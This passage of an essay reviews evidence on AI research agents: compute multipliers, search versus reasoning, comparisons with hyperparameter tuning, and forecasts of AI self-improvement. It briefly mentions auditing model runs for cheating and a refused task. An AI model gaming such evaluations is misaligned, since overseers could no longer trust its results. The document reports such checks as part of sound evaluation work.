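| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Best experts | 1 | 1 | 49 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven barely changes Opus 5.5's multiplier (2.25). An AI auditor looked for cheating in every run and found none in the final submissions of the four strongest models.

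The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The total savings are therefore uncertain too. If experiments use 80% of a developer's compute, a multiplier of 1.15 lowers total compute only to 90% of the original, while a multiplier of 4.37 lowers it to 38%.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the estimate for any one model. Until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The date of the change is less certain. When they resampled the tasks and runs, the change fell on GPT-5.2's release in only 48% of the resamples, and most of the others put it at the release of another model from around the same time.

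### Sooner, but not much further

Final scores show no such acceleration. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose only from 0.70 to 1.14.

The two measures can differ this much because early experiments in an attempt produce the large improvements and later ones add less and less. A slightly higher final score can therefore take much more compute to reach. Suppose the score grows as a fixed power of compute, score ∝ C^b. If 2.3 times the compute raises the score by 14%, as the figures for Opus 5.5 suggest, then b = ln 1.14 / ln 2.3, or about 0.16. A researcher would then need roughly 80 times the compute to double the score. The slowdown probably doesn't come from a hard ceiling, because the test's designers chose tasks whose best possible scores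 are far above the experts'.

The same flattening may explain part of the recent acceleration. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier fourfold. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.8, the score rose only 1.9-fold but the multiplier sevenfold. As models approach the flat part of the experts' curve, each small gain in score corresponds to many more hours of the experts' work, so steady improvement in the models could look like a sudden jump in efficiency. The models would still save that compute on these tasks, but the three-month doubling time might not hold on problems where scores keep rising steeply.

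With a multiplier of 2.3, a company needs less than half as much experimental compute to reach a particular result. If it spends the same compute to get the best possible result, it gains much less, because the final score rises by only 14%.

Newer models more often improve their submissions late in an attempt. Fable 5.1 raised its submission's test score after the first 30 hours in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often settled on their first working solution and used the rest of the budget to adjust its hyperparameters.

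### Where the savings come from

The models saved compute by adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access compare 540 final submissions with the published literature and label each one as a tuned version of a known recipe, a combination of known components, a structural modification of a component, or an invention. Most submissions with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned recipes, and most above that were combinations. None of the submissions was an invention, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts.

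The human experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their final submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Forty chip-hours may be too few for a new idea to show a benefit. The test therefore supports the claim that better researchers choose better among known methods, but it provides little evidence on whether a deep insight could replace a series of experiments.

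Better prediction of results probably explains some of the savings. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, given each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same attempt. They measured each error relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that, because of random differences between runs, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21.

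Models have closed about half the gap between those two numbers. They may be closer to the true limit than this suggests, because the noise estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder implements the same description. But the error has fallen only gradually, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, so better prediction alone seems unlikely to explain the sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier.

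More thinking also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made a version that couldn't sit idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Before an experiment, this version often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions under which it would stop the run. It also searched the literature more widely. On six tasks it was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at its highest setting, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

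The compute multiplier also doesn't count the compute that models use to think. The version that thought more cost 53% more per attempt, or roughly $140 more by my estimate from the published costs. A 1.38-fold gain would save 11 of the 40 chip-hours, worth about $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. The extra thinking would pay for itself only if the experiments cost about five times as much. Large training runs, which the test leaves out, easily cost that much, so the case for thinking longer is strongest for them.

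The experts were still better at accounting for noise. The strongest ones measured the run-to-run variance in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It still beat the experts' multiplier on average, perhaps because the scores in these tasks are not very noisy and a false conclusion does little harm if the final submission scores well. The same mistake would do much more harm at a company that builds several later projects on one result.

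### Less compute is not fewer experiments

Every Researcher had to use its whole budget, but the compute multiplier measures how soon a Researcher reached a score, so the experiments it ran afterwards don't affect the multiplier.

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt and the best experts about 49. These counts don't measure the same thing, so they don't directly show that better researchers need fewer experiments. About 11 of the experts' proposals never ran or stopped early, compared with two of Opus 5.5's. Experts usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each. The models may therefore have run fewer but larger experiments, as the memory researchers did in Schunn and Anderson's study.

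Among the models, the number of experiments is a poor indicator of skill. The older model o1 proposed almost as many as Opus 5.5, but its compute multiplier was about 30 times lower.

A separate trial shows even more clearly why the number of runs can mislead. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both design the experiments and write the code. It did about three times as many training runs as when it worked through the Coder, within the same 40 hours, so each run must have been much smaller on average. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, practically the same as the 0.84 it had with the Coder. If developers are short of chips, the hours matter rather than the number of runs.

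### How far the result extends

These tasks are much smaller and tidier than research at a leading company. A single reinforcement learning experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection used about ten times the entire budget of one attempt here. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, and the score the Researcher sees is a good guide to the final one. Feedback this good is rare for large training runs.

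To see how much the clear score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they couldn't see the data they would normally use to check their progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score, and their results might have dropped just as much without it.

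Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often chose public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the final score poorly. Designing a good measurement is a large part of research, but the main test supplied one.

The test also covers only experiments run one after another on a single chip. A multiplier of 2 means a researcher reaches the score in half the time on the same hardware, but they may not be able to reach it in the same time with half as many chips. A longer series of experiments lets a researcher learn from each result before choosing the next one, whereas more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Jaffe and Sherburn think models' multipliers for parallel work are probably growing faster than the ones they measured.

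The test probably understates what the models can do. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. With an equal budget, the model could think more or make several attempts and keep the best. The experts, meanwhile, had to get used to directing an AI coder. The checking model rejected far fewer of their descriptions in the last ten chip-hours than in the first ten, although rejected descriptions used none of their compute.

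Other teams can't repeat the test exactly because the tasks are secret. They would have to write new tasks and recruit new experts. Results vary so much from task to task that a different set of eight could give Opus 5.5 a noticeably higher or lower multiplier, although the 95% interval suggests it would probably still beat the experts.

### Choosing what to study

In all eight tasks, someone else had already chosen the problem. A company can save far more compute by not starting a worthless project than by running it efficiently, but the few tests of the ability to choose worthwhile projects have given much less impressive results.

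*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) measured a project's value by how quickly its paper gained citations in the first 15 months. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, mathematics and coding. A model summarised each paper's main idea without its results, and other models judged which of two ideas was the better project. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking.

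This is weak evidence that models lack taste. Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how much compute they had. Every paper in the original sample had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to recognise an idea that failed completely. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether experts would have done better, and the team accepts that this is a key weakness. All three models also came out before the acceleration that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

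*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a newer comparison that does include people, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only slightly better than chance. But the answers were scored against human preferences, not the results of doing the research, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

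The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI systems are more likely to become able to fully improve themselves in 2027 than in 2028. His reasons include the three-month doubling time and recent mathematical results that look creative.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the same trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. This raised the model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone accelerate progress, from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these numbers naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that taste keeps improving at the recent rate relative to general ability, that small tasks on one chip reflect research at leading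 companies, and that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

They also tried the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues. If AI ran a laboratory without human researchers, progress in algorithms would sustain itself for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not sustain itself at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

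## Do current research agents reason or search?

In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the newest models designed about two dozen experiments per attempt. Other AI systems run hundreds of experiments on one problem and keep whatever scores best. A system like that could get good results while understanding little about why its methods work. If today's research agents make progress mainly this way, their successes are poor evidence that better researchers need fewer experiments.

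### How the loop works

A research agent proposes a change, writes the code, runs it, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. The agent, also called AIDE, first asks a language model for several complete programs, each with a short plan. It runs the programs, each of which trains a model and scores it on held-back data. A fixed rule then picks the next step. If a program has crashed, AIDE shows the language model the error message and asks for a repair. Otherwise it usually takes the best working program and asks for a single change, such as a different optimiser. At the end it returns the highest-scoring program.

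AIDE's programs form a tree, because each new one branches off from the one it modifies. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), one complete run of AIDE produced 30 programs. The language model never chooses which program to work on next.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, separate the *operators*, the requests an agent can make of its language model, from the *search policy*, the rule that picks a program to work on. AIDE's policy is greedy, since it normally picks the best program so far. Their own agent, AIRA, can also use Monte Carlo tree search, which goes back to neglected branches. According to *FML-bench* (2026), AIRA uses a common version of this method called UCT. In its standard form, each branch gets the rating

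average score + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the branch, N is the number of times it has tried the branch's parent, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 0.2, and the agent has made 15 attempts on a branch that averages 0.80 and five on one that averages 0.75. The ratings are 0.889 and 0.905, so the agent goes back to the weaker branch.

Evolutionary systems keep a collection of past programs and show the language model several of them to modify or combine. The best known is Google's AlphaEvolve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that it sped up an important piece of Google's training code by 23%. ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, took 150 generations to get its published result on packing circles into a square.

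Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, from March 2026, is simpler. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one in 35. Together they made training a larger model 11% faster. A chart on Garry's List shows a much higher rate, 15 kept changes in 83 runs. Some of the successful edits only changed the random seed, so their gains were luck, but the speedup on the larger model suggests that most of the improvement was real.

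### Better attempts or more of them

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent whose proposals each work with probability p = 0.05 has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, while an agent with p = 0.2 has a 49% chance in three. The final scores alone wouldn't distinguish these agents, although the first needs more than four times as many experiments. When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.69/p attempts, so doubling p roughly halves the number of experiments needed.

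In practice, an agent's attempts often fail for the same reason, which makes repetition less useful. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of solving any problem in one half of a set and can never solve the rest. Its average success rate on one attempt is still 5%, but 14 attempts at each problem solve only 39% of them, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

Search also needs a reliable score, because otherwise the attempt that scores best may only be the luckiest. Toledo and colleagues measured how much this problem hurts agents on part of MLE-bench, where an agent wins a medal if its result would have placed high enough in the original competition. The agents couldn't see their programs' true test scores. Picking the program with the best test score from those already written in each run would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

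### Many first attempts

An agent's first attempt depends on what its model already knows, because it has no results to learn from yet. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came close to isolating the effect of that knowledge. They asked a model to write many programs without showing it any earlier ones, and kept the best. With a budget of $20 per method per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a code evolution system that used 500 to 800 generations on the same budget, on four of nine mathematical problems. When the model could see a random selection of its earlier working programs, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

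This suggests that elaborate rules for selecting and combining programs add little. It doesn't show that the model's knowledge is unimportant, because every method used models from the same family. However, *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the same simple methods did worse than the evolutionary systems in the three domains it tested. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have changed the count.

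People had done some of the most valuable reasoning before the search began. On one problem, a search within the usual formulation improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could explore a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the instructions also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the published circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

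### When further attempts stop helping

Extra attempts often bring small gains. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that a newer agent reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% on a set of MLE-bench competitions after 24 hours. Another 48 hours raised this to 83.1%.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the returns in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR then ran agents on a recent record and estimated each one's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The estimates ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $3,000, an agent's total gain would be only about 1.2%.

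The agents' best scores overstated their progress. When METR retested the final programs, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished, so their searches had found only noise. The gains of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held up but were modest.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR had given the agents continuous access to four H100 machines and thinks the agents used them inefficiently. When chips are always available, an agent has little to gain from thinking before it runs something. The agents therefore may not have needed all their experiments, though METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would raise the best speed they reached.

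### The same search with a weaker model

Replacing an agent's language model with a weaker one makes a large difference to its results, so the number of experiments alone doesn't explain them. The table combines results for AIDE with a comparison from *MARS* (2026) of two models in AIRA's software. The tests used different sets of competitions, so the two agents' scores aren't comparable. The last column divides the medal rate by the share of valid entries.

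| Agent | Model | Valid entries | Medals | Medals per valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11% |
| AIRA | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.8% | 31.1% | 32% |
| AIRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 20.0% | 24% |

With AIDE, o1-preview won more than five times as many medals as Llama 3.1, but less than twice as many per valid entry. Much of its advantage therefore came from writing programs that worked at all, which is closer to engineering than to research judgement. But the per-entry figures probably overstate the weaker models' ability, because those models may have failed to produce valid entries in the harder competitions.

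Toledo and colleagues found that AIDE's operators limited its performance more than its search policy did. They improved the operators by giving the model clearer instructions and a better selection of past results. The best combination of operators and search policy raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tried several models in Karpathy's loop, starting from a program with a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte. A model with 0.8 billion parameters made about 370 attempts per run, but its proposals almost never worked, and it finished at 0.9910, practically where it started. A 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.9814 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, both in fewer attempts.

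### Against ordinary hyperparameter search

Programs that tune hyperparameters automatically are much older than language models. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents offer little beyond these classical tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design. One such tool is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). It compares the settings that gave good results with those that gave bad ones and tries new settings that resemble the good ones, without using any knowledge of what a setting such as the learning rate does.

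Ferreira and colleagues gave every method 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials, and ran each search with three seeds. The classical methods could vary only 14 settings, while agents that edited the code could change anything.

| Method | Final loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | about 0.991 |
| 27-billion-parameter model, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
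| Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Opus 4.6 combined with a classical method | 0.9739 |

The difference between TPE and Opus 4.6 is far too small to be meaningful with three seeds. But the near tie shows that a program with no knowledge of machine learning could match a leading model of early 2026, at least once people had chosen sensible ranges for it to search. Those ranges reflected human knowledge, and even random settings within them achieved about a quarter of TPE's improvement.

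Some language models learned little from their own failures. Trials crashed when their settings needed too much memory, which happened in 56% of trials with random settings. Two methods built on the 27-billion-parameter model had access to the full record of past trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials crashed. The crash rate was 11% for TPE and 5% for Opus 4.6 when it edited code.

The best average came from a hybrid in which a classical method tracked the promising region and proposed most of the trials, while Opus 4.6 could replace its suggestion in 30% of trials. The hybrid beat TPE by 0.0029, about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

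Other comparisons give mixed results. On 16 competitions with tabular data, AIDE beat 51% of human entrants on average, compared with 35% for H2O, an established automatic tool. But AIDE's developers ran that test, and they allowed H2O only ten minutes of search per competition.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares a language model's search for quantum error-correcting codes with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates without a language model. The genetic algorithm scored higher on the main measure, 1,037 to 704, and needed 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. However, it used the same way of describing codes as the language model, and the main measure covered how much information a code holds, not how well the code protects that information.

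### Research without a score

In all these tests, the agent tries to improve a number that a program calculates. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no such number. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for chthe use of chips. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper on their question.

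The agents completed all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses closely resembled the authors'. Yet the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mainly failed at interpreting their experiments. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were negative. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

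An agent that drops an idea after one negative result can discard correct ideas when its tests are weak. Suppose three ideas are all correct, but each test has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. The agent then has a 34% chance of dropping all three. With tests that detect the effect 80% of the time, the chance is under 1%. A better researcher might therefore run fewer but larger experiments.

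Both agents finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This could mean that AI systems judge research better than they do it. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewing systems would also have rejected good ones.

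Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the questions in six days, so the deadline could explain part of the failure. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation.

Agents do better on research problems that can be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which agents worked in parallel on ways to use weaker models to train a stronger one. Its developers report that it did better than humans in a limited comparison.

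Reports from inside AI companies are harder to interpret. METR notes a self-reported productivity gain of around fourfold in Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview. Yet only four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to the software around it. METR advises caution about the productivity figure, and the gain could come from faster coding rather than better choices of experiment.

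### Shallow and deep improvements

Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Let λ be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. If people and agents spend x_H and x_A and find improvements at rates r_H and r_A, then

share remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast as a person, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1. After one unit of spending, the agent has found 25% of all improvements and the person 10%. They are even at about five units. After ten, the person has found 63%, while the agent has found nearly all of the 40% it can reach, so running it again adds almost nothing.

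Cunningham and Shetty don't derive the agents' reach from data. In one passage they estimate that agents in early 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to well-studied code, and in another about a month. Their model also leaves out the compute that experiments use. It assumes a fixed reach, which is plausible for one version of an agent, but a better AI model can reach higher.

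The NanoGPT speedrun includes both kinds of improvement. A person developed the Muon optimiser there through original mathematical work, and it cut training time by 21%. AI systems contributed two changes that saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by replacing slow loops and combining two operations on the chip. About 23 separate gains of 1% would be needed to equal Muon's.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the AI systems, because they started from code that people had already heavily optimised. But METR finds that the average percentage gain per contribution has stayed steady over time. The contest's first 77 records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average of about 4.4% each, so the two AI contributions were also small by the contest's usual standard. People make shallow changes too, such as lowering one constant from 30 to 15.

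### Is guided search a kind of reasoning?

This kind of search is arguably a form of reasoning. Klahr and Dunbar describe human discovery as a search too, and students in their study ran about 15 programs to work out what one key on a toy tank did. Nearly every possible edit to a training program would break it or do nothing useful, so an agent that finds an improvement once in 35 tries has ruled out almost all possible edits without running them. The 0.8-billion-parameter model couldn't do this, and its hundreds of runs were wasted.

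The less flattering reading is that this knowledge only gets an agent started, and that most of the gain comes from running many quick experiments. Autoresearch could run 700 experiments because each took five minutes. If each took a day, 700 would take nearly two years on one chip. TPE's near tie with Opus 4.6 also supports this reading, because TPE relies on repeated trials without any understanding.

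The amount of compute that research needs depends less on whether agents reason or search than on whether p, the share of proposals that work, is rising. If one proposal in ten worked instead of one in 35, autoresearch would find 20 improvements in about 200 runs instead of 700. Better models can raise p, and so can a forecaster that screens out bad ideas before the agent runs them. But a higher p saves experiments only on improvements that the agent is able to find. None of the final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined was an invention, so there is little evidence yet about how many experiments an AI researcher would need to find something like Muon.

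Researchers could separate the effect of judgement from that of running many experiments more directly by giving the same agents 700 runs, then 70, then seven. If a stronger model relies mainly on judgement, it should lose much less of its gain than a weaker one when both have fewer runs.
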